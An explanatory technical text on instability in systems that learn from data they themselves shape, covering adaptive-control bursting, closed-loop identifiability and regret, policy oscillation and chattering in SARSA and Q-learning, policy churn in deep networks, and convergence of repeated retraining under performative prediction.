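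Persistent excitation does not prevent every burst. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* describes a plant with one unknown parameter, for which a constant nonzero output provides enough excitation. The next output is y′ = θ₀y + a + u, but the controller's model leaves out the constant a. With the control u = −θ̂y + y₀, the loop has an equilibrium at y = y₀ and θ̂ = θ₀ + a/y₀. The output equals its target there because the error in the estimate cancels the missing constant.

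Near this equilibrium, with θ̂ held fixed, each step multiplies a deviation in the output by −a/y₀. With y₀ = 1 and Åström's adaptation settings, the equilibrium is stable at a = 0.9 but unstable once a exceeds about 0.955. The output then swings from one side of the set point to the other by growing amounts. During large swings the constant matters little compared with θ₀y, so the estimate moves back towards θ₀ and the swings shrink. The estimate then slowly rises again. Åström also shows that sensor noise can cause irregular bursts by making the controller's parameters fluctuate randomly.

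According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), bursting can occur in any dynamic system that is identified and controlled at the same time, if there are disturbances and too little excitation.

### Stop adapting, add a signal or estimate less

The simplest protection is to stop adapting when the data contain little information. A dead zone does this approximately. In Tsakalis's simulation, a dead zone slightly wider than the disturbance limit greatly reduced the bursts. However, the tracking error reached almost 2 when the reference was only 1, because the controller had stopped improving too early.

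Tsakalis also tested a method that uses each measurement to rule out parameter values inconsistent with the known disturbance limit. After the first large burst, the set of remaining values was too small for the estimates to drift far, and the tracking error went to zero whenever the disturbance was absent. But the first burst was about as large as without the method, since the early data ruled out very little.

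Neither method guarantees small errors if the plant itself changes. During a quiet period, the plant's parameters can move, even if only slowly, in a direction that does not show up in the data. The estimates then become wrong without drifting, and the error appears only when the signals grow again.

A designer can instead keep the data informative by adding a probing signal to the control. This disturbs the output and uses extra control effort. Turning the signal off once predictions become accurate is unsafe, because accurate predictions do not imply correct parameters. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, therefore tie the strength of the signal to the estimator's own measure of uncertainty, p. Its amplitude is

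σ = σ₀(p/p₀)^β,

where σ₀ and p₀ are the starting values and β lies between 0 and 1. They prove that the probing signal and the parameter error both go to zero for a stable plant with no measurement noise.

One example has six unknown parameters, which take three sine waves to identify, but its normal control signal contains only two. Without probing, the parameter error stopped falling before it reached zero. Both constant random probing and fading probing with β = 0.8 removed the error.

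Learning slows as the probing signal fades. The information from the signal grows with the square of its amplitude, so by a rough calculation the uncertainty p falls as the number of steps to the power −1/(1 + 2β). With β = 0.8, halving p takes about six times as many steps, whereas constant probing takes twice as many. Since p never rises in this method, the signal also does not strengthen again if the plant later changes.

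The third option is to estimate fewer parameters. In Anderson's plant, a designer could fix b̂ at 0.5 and estimate only ĉ. The constant set point is then enough to determine ĉ, and the real pole stays at −4. The loop responds at the wrong speed but does not drift into instability. The designer must know the sign and rough size of b, and a wrong sign would make the loop unstable from the start.

A softer version keeps all the parameters but penalises estimates far from a fixed prior value. *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) applies this to moving-horizon estimation, which fits the plant's state and parameters to a recent window of data. In its example, the standard method's parameter estimate drifted during uninformative periods, and the state error grew when informative data returned. The prior prevents this drift but biases the estimate if it is wrong, much as leakage does.

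### When does a good model become a bad one?

As the Rohrs plant showed, a model that fits under one controller may fail under the next. Anderson gives a simpler example, which compares the plant 1/(s + 1) with a second plant that has an extra lag,

1/[(s + 1)(0.1s + 1)].

Suppose a controller multiplies the difference between the reference and the output by a gain k. At k = 1, both loops settle at 0.5 without overshoot after a unit step in the reference. Their outputs never differ by more than about 0.06, so an engineer could reasonably use the simpler plant as a model of the other.

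At k = 100, the simple model predicts a smooth response that decays at 101 per second. With the extra lag, the loop has poles at −5.5 ± 31.3i, so the output overshoots its final value by 58 per cent and then oscillates, with the oscillations decaying at only 5.5 per second. Another lag of 0.02 seconds, which would barely affect the response at k = 1, would make the loop unstable at k = 100.

Collecting more data at k = 1 would help only if the measurements were precise enough to reveal the small difference. The stronger controller responds at higher frequencies, where the first controller produced little signal and the two plants differ most.

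The accuracy the model needs also depends on the control objective. Hardt and Recht give an example with two memory registers. At each step, the first register takes the value of the second, and the second takes the value of the control, so x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = u. If the control is zero, the starting state has no effect after two steps. The objective is to keep the registers equal by minimising the average of (x₁ − x₂)².

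The best control is u = x₂, which copies the second register into itself. The closed loop then has eigenvalues 0 and 1, which puts it at the edge of stability because a value common to both registers never fades. If the true effect of the control is α times the estimated effect, the eigenvalue of 1 becomes α, so any underestimate of the control's strength makes the loop unstable. An underestimate of 1 per cent makes the common value grow about 2.7-fold in 100 steps.

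Penalising large control actions makes the loop more tolerant of errors in the estimated effect. With a penalty of 0.05u², the best control is u = 0.8x₂, and the loop remains stable until the true effect is 1.25 times the estimate. If independent noise of equal size enters both registers, the penalty raises the average squared difference between them by about 6 per cent. Under the original objective, the designer had no reason to accept this small loss of performance for a useful safety margin.

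Better sensors can increase the sensitivity to model errors, because a controller that relies on its measurements can act more aggressively. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this for linear plants with noisy observations. It proves a lower bound on the extra cost of any controller learned from N recorded runs. Each direction in which the parameters can vary contributes a ratio, the sensitivity of the cost divided by the information in the data, and the bound is the sum of these ratios divided by 4N. Good data must therefore be most informative about the directions that matter for control.

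In one example, the actuator strength is unknown and a single parameter σ sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on control. As σ falls, the sensitivity grows as σ^(−3/2), while the information from a fixed stabilising controller approaches a constant. If σ is a hundred times smaller, reaching the same bound therefore takes about a thousand times as much data.

### Changing the controller in small steps

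Engineers can limit this problem by alternating identification and redesign. They keep the controller fixed while they collect closed-loop data, then fit a model, design a new controller and repeat. Each new controller must stay close enough to the old one for the model to remain useful.

In Anderson's example, an engineer who wants a gain of 100 could first try 10. The simple model still predicts no overshoot, but the plant with the extra lag overshoots by 14 per cent. The mismatch reveals the missing lag while the loop is still well damped, so the engineer can add the lag to the model before raising the gain.

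The small-gain theorem shows how large a step is safe. Let G be the gain of the running loop from a signal added to the control to the plant's output. Changing the feedback gain by Δ adds another loop around the running one, with a loop gain of at most |Δ|G, so the system stays stable if |Δ| is below 1/G. For the plant with the extra lag, G is 0.5 at k = 1, so the engineer can safely choose any higher gain below 3. At k = 3, G is 0.25, and any higher gain below 7 is safe. This test requires an upper bound on G but no model of the plant. Such a bound is hard to establish by experiment.

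A cautious approach takes more time because each round needs new data and often a new probing signal. It can also fail to reach a much better controller if the learner would have to use worse ones first.

*UQ-ACE* (2026) applies the same idea to critical loops in which operators cannot disconnect the controller or add strong test signals. It uses data recorded under several earlier controllers to propose settings close to the current ones. Before each trial, it checks the proposal for stability, accounting for the uncertainty that remains in the data. The method depends on a safe range of earlier controllers to learn from.

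Some algorithms update the model and controller together at every step instead. *Robustness of Online Identification-based Policy Iteration to Noisy Data* (2025) analyses one such algorithm as a feedback loop between an estimator and a rule that improves the controller. Its convergence result requires bounded data, which the analysis can guarantee if a separate controller gathers the data, but not if the controller being learned does.

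### What does it cost to learn and control at once?

Feedback can make a plant's parameters impossible to identify even when random disturbances keep the plant moving. Suppose the plant follows x′ = 1.2x + u plus noise, and the controller applies u = −0.9x. The state then follows x′ = 0.3x plus noise. A plant with x′ = 4.8x + 5u plus the same noise behaves the same way under this controller, so no amount of data from the loop can distinguish the two.

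If the designer assumes the first plant and changes the control to u = −1.2x, they will expect each disturbance to vanish in one step. In the second plant, each step would instead multiply the disturbance by −1.2. Adding a small random signal to u would have revealed the difference, because the second plant responds to u five times as strongly. Reinforcement learning agents also need this kind of variation in their actions, which is called exploration.

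*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) determines how much this hidden information increases regret for linear plants close to a known one. Regret is the extra cost over T steps compared with a controller that knows the plant. The smallest achievable worst-case regret grows as √T if some parameter change is invisible under the best controller but would alter which controller is best. It grows only as log T if some changes would alter the best controller but all of them are visible under it.

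A rough calculation explains the two rates. If a controller must add a probing signal of variance s², the signal adds about s²T to the loss over T steps. The resulting estimate has a variance of about 1/(s²T), so acting on it for T steps adds about 1/s². The total is smallest when s² is 1/√T, which gives a loss proportional to √T. If ordinary operation already provides the information, the estimate's variance at step t is about 1/t. Summed over T steps, these errors give a loss proportional to log T.

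Prior knowledge can remove the conflict. In the example above, a designer who knows how strongly the control acts can determine the rest of the plant from the observed factor of 0.3. *Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (2026) reports that when this strength is known, logarithmic regret is possible for fully observed plants if a stabilising controller is also known. Liu's result also relies on such a controller, and it covers a range of plants that shrinks as T grows. Neither result shows how to find a first stabilising controller for an unknown plant.

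In *On Stochastic Continuous-Time Linear System Identification for Adaptive Stabilization*, Hafshejani and Faradonbeh (2026) studied that task in simulations of an unstable chemical reactor. Without control, the reactor's state grows to about 10¹⁰ within 10 seconds, which leaves little time for learning. They applied random inputs during short runs, estimated the reactor's dynamics, designed a controller from the estimate, and tested whether it stabilised the reactor.

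The logarithm of the failure probability fell in proportion to the total observation time, so doubling the time would cut a 10 per cent failure rate to 1 per cent. As the variance σ² of the random input increased, the logarithm fell only in proportion to log(1 + σ²). Raising σ² from 1 to 3 helps as much as doubling the observation time, but the next two doublings require variances of 15 and 255. Hafshejani and Faradonbeh attribute these diminishing returns to the fact that the estimator must separate the effects of the state and the input. A strong input also dominates the state, so the two signals become increasingly correlated.

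They also weakened the excitation of one part of the reactor that was stable without control. The plant estimate became much less accurate, but the resulting controllers stabilised the plant about as often as before.

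## Why do value-learning algorithms oscillate when their own policy gathers the data?

Many reinforcement learning agents estimate how valuable each action is and choose actions with high estimates. Such an agent learns mostly about the situations that its current policy brings about. When its estimates change, its policy changes too, which changes the data used for the next estimates. The agent can then switch between policies forever, even though its estimates would converge if it kept to any one of them.

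### How an agent learns values

The value of an action is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards. A reward that arrives k steps later counts for γᵏ times its size, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

In temporal-difference learning, an agent updates its value estimates after each step, without waiting to see all later rewards. It compares its old estimate for an action with the reward it just received plus γ times its estimate for the next action. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an action with an estimated value of 5 earns a reward of 1 and leads to an action with an estimated value of 6. The reward plus the discounted estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the error is 1.4. With a step size of 0.1, the agent raises the old estimate to 5.14.

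SARSA applies this rule to the actions that the agent's own policy takes. It is named after what each update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. A policy improvement operator turns the value estimates into the policy. The ε-greedy operator picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. Softmax picks each action with probability proportional to exp(value/T), where a high temperature T makes the choice nearly random and a low one nearly greedy.

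A separate estimate for every action in every state is practical only for small problems. With linear function approximation, a list of features φ describes each state and action, and the estimated value is the weighted sum w·φ. The update becomes

w′ = w + αδφ, with δ = r + γw·φ₊ − w·φ,

where α is the step size, r the reward and φ₊ the features of the next state and action. The weights w are the agent state. Because different situations share features, learning about one also changes the estimates for others.

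### Why the estimates settle under a fixed policy

If the policy is fixed, the average update is α(Aw + b), where A is the average of φ(γφ₊ − φ)ᵀ and b is the average of rφ. For any vector v,

vᵀAv = γE[(v·φ)(v·φ₊)] − E[(v·φ)²],

where E denotes an average over the data. Once the agent has followed the policy for long enough, the next state and action have the same distribution as the current ones. The first average therefore cannot exceed E[(v·φ)²], which gives

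vᵀAv ≤ −(1 − γ)E[(v·φ)²].

The matrix A is thus negative definite as long as no feature is redundant. The average update brings any two weight vectors closer together, and with small steps w settles where Aw + b = 0. A corrected version of *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) gives this proof and credits the result to earlier work by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy.

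The argument fails if the data come from a different policy. Suppose the estimates for two states are w and 2w, where w is the learned weight, all rewards are zero, and the agent learns only from moves from the first state to the second. The error is 2γw − w, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a step size α, each update multiplies w by 1 + 0.8α. The weight grows without limit, which is called off-policy divergence. If the agent also learned from equally frequent moves back to the first state, each of those updates would subtract 2.2αw and the weight would shrink.

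SARSA avoids this mismatch because it learns from its own actions, but its weights w also determine the policy. A and b therefore depend on w, so the average update is no longer linear in w.

### A loop with one weight

Suppose an agent has a single weight w and two policies, A and B. Data from A pull w towards −1, data from B pull it towards +1, and the agent prefers A when w is positive. Under softmax choice it follows A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w/T)), so the average pull is towards −tanh(w/2T). If the agent fully re-evaluates w before each change of policy, then

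w′ = −tanh(w/2T).

Near zero, each round multiplies w by −1/(2T), so the loop gain is 1/(2T). The weight settles when T is above 0.5 and swings between two values when T is below 0.5. If the agent moves only a fraction α of the way each round, the multiplier near zero is 1 − α − α/(2T). At T = 0.1 this is 1 − 6α, so the weight settles for any α below one third.

| Round | T = 1, full step | T = 0.1, full step | T = 0.1, α = 0.25 |
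|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | −0.050 | −0.462 | −0.041 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| 3 | −0.012 | −1.000 | −0.010 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 0.005 |

With greedy action selection, w has no fixed point, because updates move it towards −1 when it is just above zero and towards +1 when it is just below. Full re-evaluation makes w alternate between −1 and 1. A smaller step size α reduces the oscillation to ±α/(2 − α), or about ±0.05 for α = 0.1, but does not end it. If α decays to zero, w converges to zero while the policy keeps switching. Researchers call this endless switching with bounded weights "chattering".

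*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) describes a small game that produces these pulls. The agent goes left or right once and then passes through two more states. These states are worth 0 and 1 on the left path and 2 and 3 on the right path, so going right is always better by 2. However, the agent shares one estimate between the first left state and the second right state, and another between the second left state and the first right state.

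If the agent always goes right, it learns shared estimates of 3 and 2, which make the left path appear to be worth 3 and the right path 2. A greedy agent then switches to the left, where it learns values of 0 and 1, which make the right path look better by 1. If w is the apparent advantage of going right and ρ is the probability that the agent goes right, full re-evaluation gives w = 1 − 2ρ. Under softmax choice, this is the one-weight loop above.

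### Greedy regions

*Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2010) describes the same behaviour geometrically when there are more weights. It divides the space of weights into greedy regions, each containing all the weights for which a given policy is greedy. Evaluating a policy produces a weight vector. If the vector lies in that policy's own region, the agent keeps the policy. Otherwise, it switches to the policy whose region contains the vector. Since there are finitely many policies, an agent that fully evaluates each one and finds none to keep must eventually repeat a cycle, which is called policy oscillation.

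A version of Bertsekas's two-state example shows how bad the policies in a cycle can be. In state 1, the agent can either try to stay or leave for state 2. An attempt to stay succeeds with probability 0.9 and earns a reward of 1 if it does. If it fails, the agent moves to state 2. From state 2, the agent always returns to state 1 without a reward. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent's value estimates depend on a single weight w, and its estimate for state 2 is always twice its estimate for state 1.

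When w is below 1.11, the greedy policy is to try to stay. Evaluating that policy gives w ≈ 3.9 and an estimated value of 7.8 for state 2, so the agent switches to leaving. Evaluating the policy of leaving gives w = 0, so the agent goes back to trying to stay. The true value of state 1 is about 8.3 when the agent tries to stay and 0 when it leaves, so the agent alternates between the best policy and the worst.

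*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) uses greedy regions to describe learning in small steps. Within a region, the weights move towards the vector that fits the region's policy. If that vector lies in the region, the weights can settle there. If the updates on both sides of a boundary point towards it, the weights slide along the boundary until the two updates cancel. Control engineers call this a sliding mode. At the point where the updates cancel, the policy chatters. In the one-weight loop, the boundary is w = 0.

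One example has only two states, two actions and two weights, and the weights can represent the true optimal values exactly. Three training runs used a linear version of DQN, which usually uses a neural network, and started from the same weights, with a nearly optimal policy. One converged to the optimal policy, one to an inferior policy, and one kept switching between two inferior policies. The outcome depended on random differences in the data.

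### What the theorems guarantee

Richard Sutton included SARSA's behaviour with linear estimates in a 1999 list of open theoretical questions. As Gopalan and Thoppe quote him, the weights "seem to chatter in the neighborhood of a good policy". He asked whether theorists could characterise this behaviour and establish anything about the quality of the policies involved.

*On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2023) traces the results that followed. Geoffrey Gordon observed in 1996 that chattering persists even when the step size decays. In 2001 he proved that the weights approach a bounded region if the agent uses an ε-greedy policy and changes it only between episodes.

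The inequality for a fixed policy explains why switching between policies does not make the weights grow without bound. Under every ε-greedy policy, the average update pulls the weights towards zero with a strength of at least c‖w‖, while the rewards push them with a strength of at most B, where c and B are positive constants. Once ‖w‖ exceeds B/c, the weights shrink whichever policy the agent follows. The length of w is therefore a common Lyapunov function for all the policies. Two stable rules that produce growth when they alternate, as in the earlier contraction example, share no such function.

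Weights can stay bounded even when they have no fixed point to settle at. Daniela de Farias and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2000 that a fixed point always exists if the policy changes continuously with the estimates, but may not exist if the policy jumps. In the one-weight loop, softmax choice creates a fixed point at w = 0 for every positive temperature. But the full-step agent at T = 0.1 moves away from that point, so having a fixed point does not guarantee convergence.

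To prove convergence, theorists added a smoothness condition that limits how much the policy can change per unit change in the weights. This limit is the policy improvement operator's Lipschitz constant, L. Theodore Perkins and Doina Precup proved in 2002 that an agent that fully evaluates each policy converges to a single point if L is small enough. Their proof resembles the small-gain argument. A change in policy changes the evaluated weights by at most a constant factor times as much, and that change in the weights changes the next policy by at most L times as much. If the product of the two factors is below 1, successive policies converge.

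Melo and colleagues extended this result to a version of SARSA that changes its policy at every step. They compare two effects on the distance between w and a fixed point. The restoring pull shrinks the distance at a rate of at least c, while the dependence of the data on w can increase it at a rate of at most λ, which is proportional to L. The weights converge if λ is below c. In 2019, Shaofeng Zou and colleagues added a convergence rate for a variant that keeps the weights inside a ball of chosen radius.

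Zhang and colleagues removed the limit on L, showing that SARSA with weights confined to a ball approaches a bounded region at a known rate, however sharply the policy responds to the estimates. If the rewards are not too large, this region is much smaller than the ball. The main difficulty is that the policy changes as fast as the weights. The states the agent visits still partly reflect its earlier policies, so the data never quite match the current one. The theorem does not cover ε-greedy choice directly, because small changes in the estimates can make that policy jump, but softmax choice comes arbitrarily close to ε-greedy as the temperature falls.

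### Why smoothness can make the agent behave almost randomly

For softmax choice, L is inversely proportional to the temperature T, so a small L requires a high temperature. The same temperature usually applies in every state. In the one-weight loop, full re-evaluation requires T above 0.5. At T = 0.5, an agent that correctly estimates one action to be worth 0.1 more than another chooses the better action only 55 per cent of the time. At T = 0.01, it would choose the better action almost always.

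Zhang and colleagues point out that Zou and colleagues' conditions are especially restrictive. Keeping the weights in a ball limits the difference between any two estimates, and the smoothness condition requires a temperature that is high relative to that limit. If the temperature is ten times the limit, an agent with two actions can never choose either one more than 52.5 per cent of the time. By contrast, published experiments on Atari video games used ε-greedy policies with ε as low as 0.01.

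The condition becomes stricter as the agent gives more weight to future rewards. In the corrected proof by Melo and colleagues, c is proportional to 1 − γ, and the bound on the size of the fixed point is proportional to 1/c. The largest L for which the proof holds therefore shrinks roughly as (1 − γ)² when γ approaches 1. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about a hundred times smaller. An agent also cannot satisfy the condition while gradually reducing exploration to zero, because its policy then approaches the greedy one.

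Smaller rewards relax the condition, because λ in the corrected proof is proportional to the size of the rewards as well as to L. Zhang and colleagues state instead that the analysis by Melo and colleagues needs a small L no matter how small the rewards are. Smaller rewards relax the condition in the one-weight loop too. If the pulls are towards −0.1 and +0.1 instead of −1 and +1, full re-evaluation settles at any temperature above 0.05.

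All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With small enough steps, the one-weight loop settles at every positive temperature, because the policy's response always opposes the change in w. The theorems' conditions don't depend on the direction of the response, so they must also cover loops in which the response reinforces the change.

### When does Q-learning stay bounded?

Q-learning differs from SARSA only in its target, which uses the highest estimate in the next state, whatever action the agent takes there. If the agent explores, its data therefore come from a different policy than the greedy one it is learning about, which makes off-policy divergence possible. In 1995, Leemon Baird published an example in which linear Q-learning diverges.

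Melo and colleagues prove that linear Q-learning converges under a fixed policy if the data represent greedy actions well enough. They acknowledge that practical problems will rarely meet this condition. For instance, if all actions have features of the same length, the condition requires a discount factor γ below about 0.71.

Later researchers tried to prove boundedness instead of convergence. Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that the weights of linear Q-learning eventually stay within a fixed limit if the agent uses a particular softmax policy with added random exploration. The softmax temperature rises in proportion to the length of the weight vector once it exceeds 1, so doubling large weights leaves the policy unchanged. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, showed how quickly the average squared length of the weight vector falls to a bounded level under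 this policy.

Despite the paper's title, the result is consistent with Baird because it depends on how the agent chooses actions. The theorem requires little random exploration and a nearly greedy softmax choice. The agent then mostly takes the actions that Q-learning's target assumes, so its data are nearly on-policy and the restoring pull that keeps SARSA bounded still works. SARSA's convergence theorems, by contrast, require a policy that responds only weakly to the estimates.

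A bound on the average size of the weights still allows rare, very large values. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a random process whose average never exceeds 1. At step n it jumps by n^(1/4) with probability 1/n, and between jumps it decays. The jumps become rarer but larger and never stop, so almost every run is unbounded. Q-learning's weights cannot jump this way, because each update changes them by at most an amount proportional to the step size times the sum of their current length and a constant. The paper uses this limit to prove that the weights approach a bounded set in almost every run, with explicit rates, and notes that the method also applies to SARSA. These bounds do not show whether the policies produced by weights in the set are good.

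*Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (Kim and Laber, 2026) makes the choice of step size less critical by computing the error with the new estimate for the current action instead of the old one. Solving the resulting equation for the new weights replaces the step size α with α/(1 + α‖φ‖²), which stays moderate even when α is very large. In the one-weight loop, this raises the limit on α from one third to one half at T = 0.1, and every step size is stable above T = 0.5. The guarantees for implicit SARSA still assume a smooth policy, and the one-weight loop would still chatter with greedy choice.

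### Letting the policy change more slowly than the values

An actor-critic method stores the policy separately from the value estimates. The critic estimates values, and the actor gradually shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated values. With time-scale separation within the agent, the actor learns much more slowly than the critic, so the critic has nearly finished evaluating the current policy before the actor changes it.

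Guin and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, prove that actor-critic methods converge on tasks in which every policy eventually reaches a goal, provided the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's tends to zero. In one of their examples, the critic's step size at step n is about (log n)/n and the actor's is about 1/n. This ratio shrinks slowly, and after a million steps it is still about 1/14. When their method keeps a separate estimate for every state, it also converges if the actor learns faster than the critic.

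In the game with two paths, a fast critic estimates the advantage of going right as 1 − 2ρ. The actor raises ρ when this is positive and lowers it when it is negative, so ρ settles at one half. The policy no longer oscillates, but the agent earns 1 on average, no more than it would earn by alternating between the paths. It would earn 2 by always going right.

*A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* treats many greedy value methods as a limiting case of policy-gradient methods that use value estimates, and derives an actor-critic algorithm that can interpolate between the two.

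Another option is to remove the policy's influence on how the agent weights its data. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommends grouping similar states and solving the resulting smaller decision problem. The designer fixes in advance how much each state counts within its group, so the policies converge as they would in an ordinary small problem. If every estimate is within δ of the true value, the final policy's loss is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). The corresponding bound for methods that may oscillate is 1/(1 − γ) times as large, or 100 times when γ is 0.99.

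Young and Sutton's game also groups states, but there the weight of each state depends on how often the agent visits it. If each state instead counts for half of its group, Bertsekas's method assigns the left path a value of 4/3 and the right path 2/3. The agent then goes left and never switches, although the left path is worse. Such a poor grouping has a large δ, so the error bound allows this outcome.

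### How harmful is the oscillation?

Young and Sutton present two more versions of the game, which differ only in when the rewards arrive. In all three, going right earns 2 and going left earns 0.

| Apparent advantage of going right | What a greedy agent does after full re-evaluation |
|---|---|
| 1 − 2ρ | Switches paths forever |
| 4ρ − 1 | Keeps going left if ρ starts at or below 1/4, and otherwise right |
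| −1 | Always goes left |

When the advantage is 4ρ − 1, the policy's response reinforces the estimate, so the agent can lock into either path. Smoothing the policy can help. With softmax choice, the equilibrium on the left disappears once the temperature exceeds about 0.28, and at T = 0.3 the agent still goes right almost every time. When the advantage is always −1, the policy has no effect on it, so the loop gain is zero and the agent settles at once on the worse path. Neither smoothing nor slowing the policy would make the right path look better.

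Young and Sutton ran three algorithms 30 times on each version. In the first version, Q-learning oscillated, while two actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of the paths. In the second, the algorithms mostly settled on one path or the other, though some runs of one actor-critic method appeared to settle on neither. In the third, all three consistently chose the worse path. Q-learning first moved towards the better path, then away from it as its estimates became more accurate for the states it visited.

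They also trained small neural networks with DQN on similar games. Networks with four hidden units learned to go right in every version. Networks with only two could not represent all the values at once. These smaller networks oscillated in the first version, eventually found the better path in every run of the second, and usually chose the worse path in the third. More capacity solved the problem in these tiny games, but agents in larger environments may not be able to represent every value accurately.

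Policy-gradient methods that use complete observed rewards instead of learned values avoid all three failures. The average reward in each version is 2ρ, so its gradient always points toward going right. However, these methods' gradient estimates are much noisier, which is a major reason for learning values.

The best-known evidence that oscillation hurts performance on a larger problem comes from the video game Tetris. Bertsekas reports that temporal-difference methods with 22 standard features scored a few thousand points on average, while random search over weights for the same features found policies that scored 600,000 to 900,000, so the features could support far better policies than the learning methods found. Bertsekas attributes the gap to oscillation between poor policies. But a policy-gradient method and a method based on linear programming also scored only a few thousand with these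 features, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap oscillation caused.

### Policy churn in deep networks

Deep networks can change their policies rapidly for a different reason. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the greedy action changes while DQN-type agents learn Atari games. A single update changed it in about 10 per cent of states, or about a million times per state over a typical run of ten million updates. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10 per cent of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

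The churn continued after performance had stopped improving. In Pong, about 5 per cent of greedy actions still changed with each update late in training. Although this resembles chattering, Schaul and colleagues concluded that the most likely cause was deep learning with noisy updates, in which a correction for a few states also alters the estimates for many others. They found that the loop between policy and data was not the main cause, because the churn stayed high when they copied a trained agent and continued its training on data from a fixed policy. It also stayed high when they replaced the temporal-difference targets with complete observed rewards. It fell sharply only when they limited training to a linear layer on top of fixed features.

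Churn, the frequent change in an agent's greedy action, can be useful because it makes the agent try many actions. In many of the games Schaul and colleagues tested, agents still learned well without random exploration after the first 2 per cent of training. Performance often collapsed when the researchers also made the agent act on a copy of the network that they updated only rarely. Frequent switching therefore does not by itself show that an agent's influence on its own data is destabilising it. Repeating the training on data from a fixed policy, as the researchers did, can show whether the switching depends on that influence.

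## When does retraining on data that the model has shaped settle down?

When people act on a model's predictions, the model shapes the data its operator will use to retrain it for the next deployment. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Crime forecasts that direct police patrols have a similar effect (covered in the section on deployed systems). *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out the mathematics of such loops. The word "performative" comes from earlier work on sentences that do something instead of describing it, such as "I apologize".

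### The distribution map and the threshold

Deploying a model with parameters θ produces data with distribution D(θ), where D is called the distribution map. In repeated risk minimisation, the operator deploys θ, collects data from D(θ), and then deploys G(θ), the model with the lowest average loss on those data. A model is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ, meaning that retraining returns the same model.

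In this framework, the environment has no memory. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that people in it respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed. This amounts to assuming that the population settles before the operator collects new data (time-scale separation).

Whether retraining converges depends on three constants:

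- The sensitivity L limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models differ by a distance r, their data distributions differ by at most Lr. The distance between distributions is the smallest average distance by which one must move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how much the data affect the loss. Moving a data point by a distance r changes the gradient of its loss by at most βr.
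- The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. At a distance r from the best model, the gradient is at least γr.

Suppose the operator could deploy either θ or θ̃. On the data from θ̃, the gradient at G(θ̃) is zero, because G(θ̃) is the best model for those data. On the data from θ, the gradient at the same point is at most βL‖θ − θ̃‖, because the two sets of data differ by at most L‖θ − θ̃‖. It is also at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ̃)‖, because G(θ) is the best model for the data from θ. Combining the two bounds gives

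‖G(θ) − G(θ̃)‖ ≤ (Lβ/γ)‖θ − θ̃‖.

If ρ = Lβ/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction and converges to the same stable model from any starting model. At ρ = 0.5, ten rounds of retraining bring the model a thousand times closer to the stable one, while at ρ = 0.99 the same progress takes almost 700 rounds. SARSA's smoothness condition limits a similar product.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the assumptions does not hold. Suppose the model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. The outcome is always on the opposite side of ½ from the prediction, so no stable model exists and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Retraining can also fail to settle when the loss has no curvature, even if people barely respond to the model. If the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is only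 0.01θ, retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, because a tiny change in y that flips its sign moves the best θ from one end of the range to the other.

Like the small-gain condition, the threshold is sufficient for convergence but often stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues used real data on 18,357 people to simulate loan applicants who adjust three of their ten recorded features to look more creditworthy. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the features were hard to change and diverged when they were easy to change. With single gradient steps instead of full retraining, the model still converged at the lower sensitivities, although none of the settings met the condition in their theorem for that method.

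### Predicting a mean that responds to the prediction

The simplest case has one parameter. A model predicts an average, and the average responds by becoming m + eθ, where θ is the prediction. With squared loss, the best model for the new data is their mean, so each round of retraining gives

θ′ = m + eθ.

Here β equals γ, so ρ is the absolute value of e. The table starts from θ = 0 with m = 1.

| Round | e = 0.8 | e = 1.2 | e = −1.2 |
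|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 2.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 5.37 | −0.49 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 7.44 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 25.96 | −2.36 |
| 20 | 4.94 | 186.69 | −16.97 |

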